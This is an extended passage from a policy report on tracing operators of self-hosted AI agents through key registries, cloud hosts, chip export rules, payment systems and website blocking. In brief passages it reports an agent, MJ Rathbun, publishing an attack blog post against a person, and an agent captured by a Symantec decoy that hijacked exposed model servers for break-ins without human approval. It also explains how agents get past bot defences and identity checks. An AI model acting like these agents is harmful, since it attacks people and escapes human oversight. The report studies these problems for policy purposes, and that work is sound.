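A default signature becomes more useful if the operator can register the key. The June draft of the AI AGENT Act would let home users register with the FTC, and *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes an international system that would also accept them. Drake's proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force and that expires after six months unless updated. The April version expired on 16 October 2026. Drake is affiliated with 1id.com, which appears in the draft as an issuer of these identities and could benefit if others adopted the system.

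The design copies the system for internet domain names. A central authority would set the rules, registry operators would keep the databases, and competing registrars would enrol agents. A self-hoster would go to a registrar, which would check what protects the agent's key, record a permanent identity and issue login tokens in a format that many websites already accept. The strength of the protection determines the agent's trust level:

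- **Sovereign:** a security chip in the computer holds the key.
- **Portable:** a smart card or USB security key holds it.
- **Enclave:** a protected part of the processor holds it, as on Apple devices.
- **Virtual:** a simulated security chip on a virtual machine holds it.
- **Declared:** ordinary software holds it, with no hardware protection.

The hardware is mainly meant to stop one person from creating many identities. At the top level, each physical chip can support only one identity within a registry's section of the system, so an operator with 90 agents would need 90 chips. At the declared level, extra identities cost almost nothing. Drake therefore expects services to treat the levels differently. A bank might accept only the top two levels, while a chat service might accept all five but allow declared agents fewer requests. A declared agent could earn more trust over time through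 independent reputation services.

Self-hosted agents can rank above the lowest level. A home computer with a suitable security chip could qualify for the highest level. MJ Rathbun's virtual machine would probably have qualified for the virtual or declared level.

A high trust level also does not identify the operator. Drake writes that human operators are "accommodated but not required", and the levels measure only how firmly an identity is tied to hardware. An agent with a declared identity could build a reputation under a made-up name, then abandon that name after causing harm and enrol again. Losing the reputation may be enough to deter an operator who has spent months earning it, but an injured person would still need a registrar or another company that knew the operator's name.

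## Cloud hosting, rented chips and home computers as chokepoints

An operator can delete a signature from open software, but the software still has to run on a computer. If the operator rents that computer from a hosting company, a government could require the company to identify them. How useful computing power is as a chokepoint depends on what hosting companies can see and how much an operator can do on a home computer.

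### What a hosting company can see

Hosting companies rent out computers in data centres, usually as virtual machines, each of which is a share of a larger computer that behaves like a separate one. Some also rent out GPUs, the chips that do most of a language model's calculations. The company knows which card or account the customer pays with, the contact details they gave and the network addresses they log in from. It also knows the machine's size and how heavily it is used. It can record how much traffic the machine sends and where, although encryption hides most of the contents.

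A hosting company normally can't tell that a customer is running an agent, because customers install their own software. If someone runs OpenClaw on a small virtual machine and uses a vendor's model, the host might notice regular connections to the vendor and to many websites, but a price-comparison program with a chatbot could produce the same pattern. If the model runs on a rented GPU instead, the host sees no connections to a vendor, only a busy chip that might equally be generating images. The host could in principle search an unencrypted disk, but contracts and privacy law generally discourage this without a complaint or a court order. Companies that run open-weight models for their customers can see more, because they handle the prompts.

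Customer checks are more useful after an incident than before one. If an investigator traces an agent to a server, the host can look up who rented it, even if the host never knew about the agent. But the host can't tell in advance which customers will run agents, so a rule requiring checks would have to cover everyone who rents a server, including people who only want to host a family blog.

### The 2024 proposal to identify cloud customers

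On 29 January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have required cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when customers used their services for large AI training. As Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) explains, it would have applied to US providers of "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), or computing power and storage rented over the internet, and to their foreign resellers. The Secretary of Commerce could have exempted some providers and restricted customers from certain countries.

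The reporting requirement would have had little effect on self-hosted agents. It covered the training of large models that could help with malicious hacking, and let the Secretary decide which models counted as large. Someone who downloads a finished model does no training, so there would be nothing to report.

The identification requirement was much broader. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, it covered processing, storage and network services on which customers can run software they choose, including virtual machines. It would have applied to a small server running OpenClaw if the customer was foreign. If MJ Rathbun's operator lived outside the US and rented from an American host, the host would have had a verified name to give a court. The rule would not have required the host to verify an American operator's identity,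 though providers would still have had to ask every customer for some information to determine which ones were foreign.

Hosting companies objected to the cost. Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* reports that some thought their existing security measures were enough, and that commenters warned that good-faith AI developers would move to providers outside the US. The burden would have fallen on smaller companies as well as giants such as Amazon, and a company that rents out servers for a few dollars a month can't spend much on checking each customer's passport. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) describes most members of the trade association, which represents cloud and hosting companies, as small or medium-sized businesses.

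The Commerce Department appears not to have issued the final rule that Akin Gump expected. It stopped taking comments on the proposed rule on 29 April 2024. Two years later, Digital Policy Alert's *United States of America* entry still gave the rule's status as "processing consultation". *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, also lists it as proposed but not enacted.

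### The November 2026 rule on Chinese access to chips

A narrower US rule did take effect on 19 November 2026. It comes from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls. Since 2009 BIS had held that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could therefore legally rent one in a third country. BIS (2026) says the new rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the restrictions this way.

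According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company that supplies advanced chips needs a licence if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also covers data centres serving companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. Data centres that already provide this much power have 90 days to get a licence.

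"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, counted across data centres that are linked to work as one. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip introduced in 2022, rates about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s.

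The rule gives data centres a strong reason to identify their biggest customers and those customers' owners. US export licences for chips going to China already include a similar condition. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the company receiving the chips must use rigorous KYC procedures to keep prohibited users from accessing them remotely. But these measures govern which companies can use large numbers of chips, mainly to develop AI. A person who rents one H100 to run an agent uses less than a seven-hundredth of the November threshold.

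### How much memory a model needs

Memory is usually the main obstacle to running a model at home, because all of its parameters have to fit. The calculation is simple:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly release models with 16 bits per parameter, and users compress them to 4 bits, which reduces their quality somewhat. At 4 bits, a model with 30 billion parameters needs 15 GB, and one with a trillion needs 500 GB.

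| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware that can hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB | One 32 GB gaming card |
| 120 billion | 240 GB | 60 GB | Three gaming cards, or one 80 GB data-centre chip |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | Eight 80 GB data-centre chips |

The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. Suppose it has 48 layers and each layer stores 1,024 two-byte numbers for every token, or about 0.1 MB per token across all layers. An agent that has read and written 100,000 tokens of web pages, instructions and replies would then need about 10 GB in addition to the memory for the model itself.

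A 30-billion-parameter model with that much working memory needs about 25 GB, which fits on Nvidia's top gaming card, the 32 GB RTX 5090. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the card's price at under $2,500 in August 2025. Renting can cost more for an agent that runs all day. An H100 chip rented at $3 an hour, a plausible price in 2025, costs about $2,200 a month. Weaker chips rent for less, but an operator who wants to run an agent constantly may buy a card just to save money, and would then have no host.

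The largest open-weight models are harder to run at home. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has a trillion parameters, and this year's Kimi K3.1 Pro is probably not much smaller. Eight rented H100s would cost $24 an hour, or about $17,500 a month. In 2025 Apple sold a desktop computer with 512 GB of memory for roughly $10,000, which could hold 500 GB of parameters but almost nothing else. Two of these computers, for about $20,000, would let an operator run a model of this size without a hosting company, although it would run slowly.

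An operator who uses a vendor's model doesn't need GPUs, because the harness is an ordinary program that an old laptop can run. Checks on GPU rental would therefore probably have missed MJ Rathbun's operator.

### How far home models trail the best ones

Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, by finding how long ago the best closed model had the score that an open-weight model has now. Epoch AI has done this for models that fit on a gaming graphics card and for open-weight models of any size. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) measures the lag in hacking ability, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it for individual models.

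| Open-weight model | Lag behind the best closed models | Date of estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best that fits on one gaming card | 6–12 months | August 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Best of any size | 4 months on average | May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.3, the best at hacking | 6–7 months | October 2026 | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | December 2026 | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo | 177 days | December 2026 | Raschka |

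In Epoch AI's data, one model small enough to run on a home computer outscored OpenAI's o1 nearly eight months after o1 came out. The model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with about 30 billion parameters, was released in late July 2025 and scored 53 on an index that combines several tests of ability. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and it scored 52.

The estimate for home computers is the most important one here and the oldest. Epoch AI adds that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the lag in practical use may be somewhat longer. This seems especially likely for agents, which have to stay on track through long tasks.

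If the lag of 6 to 12 months still holds, a gaming card in December 2026 can run a model about as good as the best closed models from sometime between December 2025 and June 2026. MJ Rathbun published its attack in February 2026, within that period, and writing an angry blog post probably didn't require the best model available. Someone could perhaps run a similar agent today without a vendor or hosting company, though it would still need an account on GitHub or another platform.

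The lag also suggests how long checks on hosting companies could stay useful for a new and dangerous ability. At first, only closed models have it. About four months later, it appears in large open-weight models, which most people have to rent hardware to run. Between 6 and 12 months after closed models first have it, it appears in models that can run on gaming cards. Hosting companies would therefore be the main chokepoint for about two to eight months. This estimate is rough because it combines averages from different years and some abilities will spread faster than others.

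Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. GLM-5.3 is unlikely to fit on a gaming card, since GLM-4.5, an earlier model in the series, had 355 billion parameters and would need about 178 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter. Until a home-sized model can do the same work, a criminal who wanted to repeat the test would probably have to pay a hosting company, which could check their name. Once one can, the criminal will be able to run the attacks at home without a hosting company, paying only for electricity.

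### Using someone else's computer

Some operators avoid customer checks by using other people's computers. The security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and in the summer of 2026 the decoy captured the instructions of an agent built to take over such services. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the agent used other people's models to plan and carry out break-ins, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human for approval. Its targets included model servers left open to the internet and company systems connected to paid accounts with vendors.

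The owner of the model pays for the computing power, while the operator stays anonymous and avoids a vendor's bans for abuse. If the model runs on a rented server, the host may have verified its customer's identity correctly, but that customer is the victim, so an investigator who traces the attack to the server and asks who rents it will get the wrong name. The owner's logs might help the investigator get further, if the owner kept any.

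Better security would do more than better identity checks to deal with model servers left open without a password. Developers could make the server software require a password by default, and hosting companies could warn customers whose servers are open. Knowing who the customer is helps a little, because the host then has someone to warn.

It is hard to tell how common these takeovers are. Symantec's decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but most came from people or programs looking for models, trying stolen keys or probing for exposed files. The decoy did not carry out the agent's instructions, so the incident does not show how many real models the operators had taken over. A stolen model is unreliable because its owner can notice the bill and shut the model off at any time.

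Customer checks by hosting companies could still reach a careless hobbyist, who is unlikely to break into a stranger's server to avoid showing identification. The checks would be least reliable against the operators who do the most harm, since they may already be willing to commit crimes and could steal computing power instead.

### Whether large fleets still need rented chips

Supporters of these checks can accept that one agent can run on a home computer and still argue that thousands cannot. If the worst harms come from large fleets of agents, their operators will have to rent chips from a relatively small number of companies.

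Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China. A US rule could therefore cover most of it, although some operators would move to hosts in more permissive countries. Stewart (2026), in an earlier issue, gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents in the near future, assuming they use cheap models. Gaming cards in home computers would run at most a small share of them.

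But a fleet can do damage long before it reaches that size. For example, 1,000 agents might share a 30-billion-parameter model. Each 80 GB chip would hold one copy of the model and have 65 GB left for the agents' working memory.

| | Long tasks (100,000 tokens each) | Short tasks (10,000 tokens each) |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory per agent | 10 GB | 1 GB |
| Agents per 80 GB chip | 6 | 65 |
| Chips for 1,000 agents | 167 | 16 |
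| Rent at $3 per chip-hour | About $12,000 a day | About $1,150 a day |
| Agents per 32 GB gaming card | 1 | 17 |

These figures count only memory. The agents on a chip also share its processing power, so a fleet that had to react quickly would need more chips, while one whose agents mostly waited could use fewer.

The operator of a fleet doing long tasks would almost certainly have to rent chips, and would spend enough to justify an identity check by the host. But even that fleet would use less than a quarter of the November 2026 threshold, so a rule aimed at fleets would need a much lower limit. The limit would also have to keep falling. Stewart reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology, so the same number of chips can support more agents each year.

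A smaller fleet of agents doing short tasks could run at home. Moltbook, the social network for agents, had about 90 agents per person, and six gaming graphics cards could run 90 agents. At Epoch AI's 2025 price, the cards would cost less than $15,000.

A single home computer can cause some harms that look like the work of a fleet. Flooding a website with 10,000 fake reviews of 300 tokens each would take 3 million tokens, which a home computer generating 50 tokens a second could write in about 17 hours. The operator would still need accounts to post the reviews, but no hosting company would have a record of the work.

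Incident records would show how much of the problem hosting companies can address. After each serious case, investigators could publish the number of agents involved and whether the model and the harness ran on rented, owned or stolen machines. If most harmful fleets were large and rented, customer checks would deserve much more support than they have received since 2024. Governments could also compare hosting companies that verify their customers with similar companies that don't, by counting confirmed abuse cases per thousand servers before and after the checks begin. A fall in cases at the companies that verify would mean little if cases rose by the same amount at those that don't.

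## Payments as a chokepoint

An operator who runs an agent entirely at home leaves no record with a hosting company, but the agent may still have to pay for things such as a domain name or database access. An operator who commits fraud also has to receive money. The law requires banks to verify their customers' identities, so payments are an obvious point at which to identify operators. How well this works depends on the payment method and on whether the harm involves a payment.

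### One purchase, two ways to pay

Imagine that an operator tells a self-hosted agent to rent a small server for $20 a month. A card payment would go through these steps:

1. The operator gives the agent a card number, or lets it use one saved in a browser.
2. The agent fills in the hosting company's checkout form.
3. The hosting company's payment processor screens the order for fraud and sends it to the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard.
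4. The network passes the request to the card's issuer, normally the operator's bank. The issuer approves it, refuses it or asks for more proof that the cardholder is present.
5. The issuer pays the hosting company through the network and bills the operator.

The agent could instead pay with a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency whose issuer aims to keep each coin worth a fixed amount, usually one US dollar.

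1. The operator buys coins from an exchange, a business that trades cryptocurrency for ordinary money, or receives them from someone else.
2. The operator puts the coins in a wallet, which holds the secret keys that control them, and lets the agent use it.
3. The agent signs a payment with one of the keys.
4. The agent or a go-between submits the payment to a blockchain, a shared public ledger.
5. The hosting company spends the coins, sells them on an exchange or redeems them with the issuer.

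Several companies along these two routes could ask who is paying.

| Party | Whose identity it normally knows | What it could demand |
|---|---|---|
| Card issuer | The cardholder | Proof that the cardholder approved the purchase |
| Card network | Banks and registered agent companies | Registration of the agent |
| Merchant's processor | The merchant | A signature from a registered agent |
| Wallet provider | Its customer, if the provider holds the keys | A customer check before opening the wallet |
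| Stablecoin issuer | Those who buy from it or redeem with it directly | A customer check at redemption; some can also freeze coins |
| Exchange | Its customers | A customer check before any trade |

### What the card networks require of agents

Visa and Mastercard both run programmes that give approved agents their own means of payment. Visa supplies a token that stands in for the customer's card number. Before an agent can get tokens, Visa must approve the company behind it, and the company must enter the agent in a registry. Visa also checks the agent's digital signature each time the agent asks for payment details, and issues no token unless the signature is valid.

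The programme is designed for businesses. An intermediary enrolling an agent company must supply the company's legal name, website and city, and either a business number or details of its relationship with a merchant's bank. Someone running OpenClaw on a laptop would usually have no company to enrol. The registration identifies the company that provides the agent, while the customer's card identifies the person using it.

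Mastercard similarly registers and verifies each agent before letting it pay with tokens, and merchants can check an agent's signature and block traffic they don't trust (Fourez, 2025, *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*). According to product documentation quoted in PPC Land's *Mastercard bets future payments run through AI agents instead of people*, "only registered agents can transact". This is true of the tokens, but registered agents can also enter a one-time code in the card fields of an ordinary checkout form, and an unregistered agent can type its owner's card number into the same form.

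Visa has also changed its general rules. According to FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, the rules have required identity verification and a Visa token for purchases by agents since April 2026, while Mastercard's public transaction rules still don't mention agents. But a bank or merchant can apply Visa's rule only if it knows that an agent is making the purchase.

Merchants largely decide whether to sell to an agent. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* specifies how they can verify a signed request, and Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* describes a system in which merchants set their own rules for agents. A shop may turn away an agent that has no signature, or sell to it without realising that it isn't a person.

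Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, focuses more on the customer's consent. Its "mandates" are signed instructions that set out what an agent may buy and within what limits. FBT Gibbons describes one mandate for the customer's general intent and another for the contents of the shopping cart. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* reports that Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, in April 2026. In principle, a self-hosted agent could carry its owner's mandate without appearing in any company's register. An agent without a mandate can still try to buy from shops that don't ask for one.

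### The agent that pays with its owner's card

When an agent enters its owner's saved card number, the bank sees an ordinary online purchase, because the number is the same whoever enters it. The bank can therefore identify the owner but not the agent.

Many banks check online purchases with 3-D Secure, which examines up to 150 pieces of information, including the buyer's device and network address. FBT Gibbons explains that an agent can fail this check if it runs in a data centre or doesn't type with a human rhythm. The bank then asks for extra proof, such as a code sent by text message, and the purchase may time out. But an agent using its owner's browser looks much less suspicious, and the owner can enter the code. Many US purchases also don't go through this check.

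US law gives banks little reason to ask whether software made a purchase. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that if a customer gives an agent their credentials, the law presumes that the agent's transfers from their bank account are authorised, even when it exceeds its instructions. The law applies a broader test of apparent authority to credit cards, which arguably gives a similar result, although customers can still dispute charges for goods that never arrive. Visa's rules also make cardholders responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", according to TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*.

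Knowing the cardholder is often enough for attribution, even if no one knows the agent's name. If an agent rents a server with its operator's own card and uses it to break into a company, a court can ask the hosting company which card was used, and then ask the issuer whose card it was. A single-use virtual card doesn't change much, because it hides the customer's details from the seller but normally not from the issuer.

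Identifying the cardholder does not always identify the person using the agent. A stolen card leads investigators to the theft victim, and a company card shared by 200 employees leads only to their employer. An identifier for each agent would help the employer find out whose agent was responsible. If the agent never paid for anything connected with the harm, investigators may not know which bank to ask.

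### Stablecoin payments without an account

The x402 standard, developed by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, lets an agent pay a website without a card or an account. When the agent requests something, the site replies with a price and code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers reserved in the 1990s but websites rarely used. The agent then repeats its request with a signed payment attached. A go-between called a facilitator checks the signature and submits the payment to the blockchain.

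Coinbase advertises that buyers using the x402 payment standard need "no checkout page, card form, or signup flow". An agent without an identity credential can therefore pay like any other customer. The standard has an optional sign-in feature, which x402 describes as a way to prove control of a wallet. It shows that the same wallet has returned, but not who owns it.

Additional checks depend on the facilitator. Coinbase's facilitator rejects payments involving addresses that are under US sanctions or that Coinbase considers high-risk. This stops some known criminals, but an operator can create a new wallet with no history in seconds. Coinbase's documentation says that anyone can run a facilitator, so a seller who doesn't want these checks can use another one.

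Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) identify the underlying problem in *SoK*, a survey of blockchain payments between agents: "Authentication verifies access but does not establish attribution." A valid signature proves that the sender had the right key, but it doesn't show whether the intended agent used the key, on whose behalf, or whether a thief had copied it. The ledger records the payment but not the reason for it.

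Developers are trying to add the missing information. The Internet-Draft *x402-delegation-binding* (2026) addresses what it calls the "agent credential gap", which exists because a permission to spend can name the agent with any address or pseudonym. Proof's *Introducing x401* proposes a companion to x402 that would let a website require proof of identity before serving an agent. Either could help a seller that wants to know its customers, but sellers have little reason to require proof of identity for a one-cent payment.

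### Exchanges and stablecoin issuers

People who use ordinary money to buy cryptocurrency usually have to identify themselves. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the main international standards against money laundering, and member countries put them into national law. Its tenth recommendation requires financial institutions to verify their customers' identities. FATF applies similar duties to businesses that exchange cryptocurrency or hold it for others. Zhang and colleagues point out that these businesses need to know who is on the other side of a payment and screen for suspicious transfers.

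People who hold their own keys fall outside most of these duties because they are not running a financial business. They can download wallet software, create a wallet and receive coins from another private wallet without showing identification. They would face a customer check only if they used an exchange or a company that held the coins for them.

The stablecoin issuer is a different kind of chokepoint. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain investigations company TRM Labs, found that 99.6% of x402 payments by value used USDC, a stablecoin issued by Circle. Circle can freeze USDC even in a wallet whose owner has never been its customer. A criminal could switch to another coin, but nearly every seller in the x402 catalogue asks for USDC.

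A freeze takes away money without revealing who owned it. FBT Gibbons reports that most stablecoin companies will act only on a request from a court, the police or another government authority. A victim therefore has no equivalent of a card chargeback, which can return the money for a disputed purchase. By the time an authority acts, the recipient may have moved the coins.

### How much agents are paying

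Payments through x402 are still small, and most don't seem to come from agents. Hodge counted $52.7 million in about 199 million payments between May 2025 and September 2026, or roughly 26 cents each. Excluding payments from wallets to themselves, bulk payments from one or two buyers, and payments to sellers with fewer than ten customers left $25.6 million. He estimated that between 0.6% and 7.5% of that came from agents, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million.

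The range is wide because agents are hard to recognise on a blockchain. A simple program that buys weather data every hour leaves the same kind of record as an agent that decided to buy it. Hodge's looser test counted wallets that made small payments of varying sizes. His stricter test also required activity over several months and either an entry in a public register of agents or payments to more than one seller. An agent that always buys the same thing at the same price would fail both tests, so even the higher figure could be too low.

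| Payments | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| x402, all payments found by Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026 | $52.7 million |
| x402, without identified test payments and self-dealing, according to Visa | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | $15.0 million |
| Machine Payments Protocol, a rival from Stripe and Tempo | First few weeks from mid-March 2026 | About $25,000 |

The last two figures come from Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, which puts the average payment at "a fraction of a cent". But its totals give averages of about 14 cents for x402 and 22 cents for the rival protocol. According to *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, by the investment firm a16z crypto, the headline figure for x402 payments over one 30-day period was $24 million, but only $3 million appeared on the blockchain, and only $1.6 million remained after an analyst removed trades that wallets had made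 with themselves.

The card programmes are also at an early stage. Visa and its partners had completed only hundreds of agent purchases by December 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Prepares Merchants for AI at the Checkout*. TinyFish reports that by July 2026 more than 30 European card issuers were taking part in live purchases, but with just four merchants. These figures exclude agents that use their owners' saved cards, and those agents could easily be the largest group.

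Small payments are hard to police even when they are visible. Hodge notes that they fall below nearly every threshold for payment value but exceed nearly every threshold for payment count. A bank that investigates transfers above $10,000 would miss 40,000 payments of 26 cents, and a bank that investigated every wallet that makes many payments would mostly find ordinary programs.

### Whether agents leave anywhere to check identity

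Some writers think agents could make payment checks largely ineffective. *Private Again* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of someone buying a book on a sensitive subject through an agent. The agent shops through its own account, pays with cryptocurrency or a single-use card, and sends the book to a parcel locker, so the shop cannot connect the purchase with the reader. Mukherjee and Chang see benefits in this, since a shop that doesn't know its customers can't charge them more because of their race or where they live. But they worry that customers would also struggle to prove discrimination when it did occur.

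They contrast this with Silk Road, an online drug market that accepted only Bitcoin. Regulators could require customer checks where people exchanged Bitcoin for ordinary money. They argue that an agent can hide the account, payment and delivery at the same time, so "there is no clean rail at which identification can be mandated".

This is a persuasive description of what the shop sees, but it is less persuasive about the payment, because both their examples usually involve a company that knows the customer. The single-use card has an issuer, and an exchange probably sold the cryptocurrency to someone whose identity it had checked. Using an agent doesn't remove either company's legal duties. Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge in a footnote that payment data or a delivery address could defeat the buyer's anonymity.

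The traditional reply is that criminals must eventually cash out. Someone who steals $1 million in stablecoins will probably want to spend it on a home or a car, but most sellers want ordinary money, which the thief normally has to get through an exchange. Since the blockchain is public, an investigator may be able to follow the coins to the exchange and ask it for the customer's name. A thief who uses agents to steal the coins still has this problem.

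But the reply applies much more to profits than to running costs. A criminal can use stolen stablecoins to buy AI services and web browsing through x402 without converting them into dollars. An operator who needs only $100 in stablecoins might get them from a friend, and someone who isn't trying to make money has nothing to cash out. Even a thief with large profits may find an exchange in a country with lax rules or use an account in another person's name.

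Mukherjee and Chang suggest that companies that provide agents could keep records and release them only when a judge approves. That would work for a company with customers, but a person running OpenClaw at home is their own provider and could delete the records. Their other suggestion, insurance or a compensation fund for victims of fraud, would work even if no one identified the operator.

### Which harms need a payment

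Payment checks are most useful against harms that cannot happen without moving money. The table sorts some common harms by how much they depend on payment.

| Harm | Payment needed | Who might know the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud or extortion | The victim has to send money or something else of value | The bank or exchange that receives it |
| Purchases with a stolen card | The victim's card pays | Possibly no one in the payment chain; the delivery address may help |
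| Large-scale scraping | Often pays for browsers, proxies or data | A card issuer, or an exchange that sold the coins |
| Harassment | Little or nothing | A hosting company's bank records, if the operator rented a server |

Payment checks are least useful against harassment, because an agent running on its operator's own computer can post insults from free accounts. MJ Rathbun's rented server may have left a payment record, but stricter checks would give such an operator another reason to use a home computer.

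Scraping, or using software to copy large amounts of information from websites, falls in between. A small scraper may cost nothing to run, but a large one often needs outside services, especially once websites start blocking it. ibw.se.ro's *AI agents are starting to buy things. But how much?* gives the example of Firecrawl, which sells web scraping through x402 for $0.01 a query to anyone with a wallet. At that price, 10,000 queries cost $100 and a million cost $10,000. Someone making a million queries would probably need to buy the coins through an exchange, unless they already earned cryptocurrency. But Firecrawl would see only a wallet, so a website owner who wanted to complain would need Firecrawl's records, then a way to trace the wallet, and finally the exchange's cooperation.

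Fraud depends most on payment because the criminal has to receive something of value. An agent can write the messages and hold the conversations, but the victim's money still has to go to an account or wallet. The receiving bank can check the account holder in the same way whether a person or an agent ran the scam, so it doesn't need an agent credential. But the bank has to be confident that the account holder is the person who controls the money, and criminals often get around this by paying other people for the use of their accounts.

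## Refusing or limiting service to unidentified agents

An agent that never pays for anything still has to deal with services such as shops, forums and code hosts. These services can set their own terms for agents without waiting for a bank or a new law, and some already turn agents away. But a service can enforce its terms only if it can recognise agents, and many are hard to tell apart from people.

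### From full refusal to an extra question

Default-deny is the strictest policy. A service can also let unidentified agents in on worse terms than other visitors.

| Response | What happens to the agent | Does the service have to recognise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Full refusal | It gets an error page | Yes |
| Slower service | It can make only a few requests a minute, or has to solve a computing puzzle first | No, if everyone faces the same limit |
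| Read-only access | It can read public pages but not log in, post or buy | Yes, unless the service checks everyone who logs in |
| A fee | It pays for each page | Yes, unless people pay too |
| Extra confirmation | A person has to approve important actions | No |

Amazon's terms of service limit agents to a form of read-only access. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), they require agents to identify themselves and restrict them to the public part of the site. Cloudflare, which provides security services to websites, runs a marketplace where site owners can charge AI companies for each page their software collects. But *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) points out that a site has to detect the software before it can charge for access.

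Slower service mainly deters visitors who want a lot of pages. Anubis, a free program, makes each visitor's computer solve a small puzzle before a page loads. A two-second puzzle would barely delay a person or an agent that wants one page, but it would add about 23 days of computer time to copying a million pages. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anubis stopped three simple scraping programs but none of the six AI agents tested, which ran full browsers and could solve the puzzle.

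A service can apply the same limits to everyone without telling agents from people, but those limits also burden people. For example, a forum could make every new account wait a day before posting, which would slow down a fleet of agents but also delay a person with an urgent question.

### Cloudflare's default for new websites

More than 20% of web domains use Cloudflare, so its defaults affect much of the web. On 1 July 2026, Cloudflare employees Lee and Becker announced in *Your site, your rules* a new default for websites that join from 15 September. Unless the owner chooses otherwise, these sites block agents, as well as crawlers that collect text to train AI models, on pages with advertisements. Crawlers that only index pages for search can still get in, but crawlers that combine search with training, such as Google's and Bing's, cannot.

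The default covers fewer websites than it might seem to:

- **New websites** get the new setting, including those on Cloudflare's free plan. Their owners can block agents on every page, only on pages with advertisements, or not at all.
- **Existing websites** keep their settings for agents. The September change affects them mainly if they already block AI training, because they then also block the combined crawlers. Owners could opt out beforehand, as Cloudflare's *New options to manage AI traffic* explains.
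- **Pages without advertisements** stay open to agents by default, even on new websites.

Cloudflare defines an agent as automated software acting for a person, usually in real time. Examples include ChatGPT fetching a page to answer a question, and Claude or Gemini operating a Chrome browser. Under the default, a new recipe site with advertisements would block an agent looking for a soup recipe, but a new shop without advertisements would allow an agent to browse. The default would not have affected MJ Rathbun, since GitHub was not a new website.

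Cloudflare blocks agents according to their purpose, so an agent can be blocked by default even if it identifies itself. Lee and Becker reason that an advertisement shows that the owner wanted a person to see the page. An agent doesn't look at advertisements, even when its operator is known. Cloudflare labels software "Verified" if it represents itself honestly and doesn't abuse its access. It used to allow verified software by default, but now the label only makes an agent eligible for access, and the site's rule for the agent's category determines whether it gets in. Cloudflare still blocks any unverified software it detects by default.

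This weakens the case for a compliant tier. An agent that identifies itself gets an error message on a page with advertisements, but it would get the page if it passed as a person. Lee and Becker say they want honesty to earn more access, and it still can on sites whose owners choose to admit verified agents. They also acknowledge that their system may not extend beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable."

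Wang and colleagues tested Cloudflare's earlier free controls by turning on both settings for blocking AI and sending seven agents to a website they had built. Six agents finished every task. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which its directory lists as a verified bot, so Cloudflare probably recognised Manus because it had identified itself.

### Which signals show that a visitor is an agent

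Websites can also look for agents that don't identify themselves. They can examine the visitor's network address, the message that opens an encrypted connection, and the labels the browser sends to describe itself. Scripts on the page can check the device's screen, fonts and processor, and the site can record how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse.

Much of this evidence describes the computer and the browser, so it stops being useful when an agent works in its owner's own browser.

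| Signal | Agent in a company's data centre | Agent in its owner's browser |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Often belongs to a hosting company, though some agents use home addresses for hire | The owner's home or office |
| Connection greeting | Often distinctive | Usually the same as the owner's |
| Browser and device details | Often odd or unusually uniform | Mostly the owner's |
| Cookies and logins | Separate from the owner's unless the owner logs in | Can be the owner's |
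| Typing, scrolling and mouse use | The agent's | The agent's |

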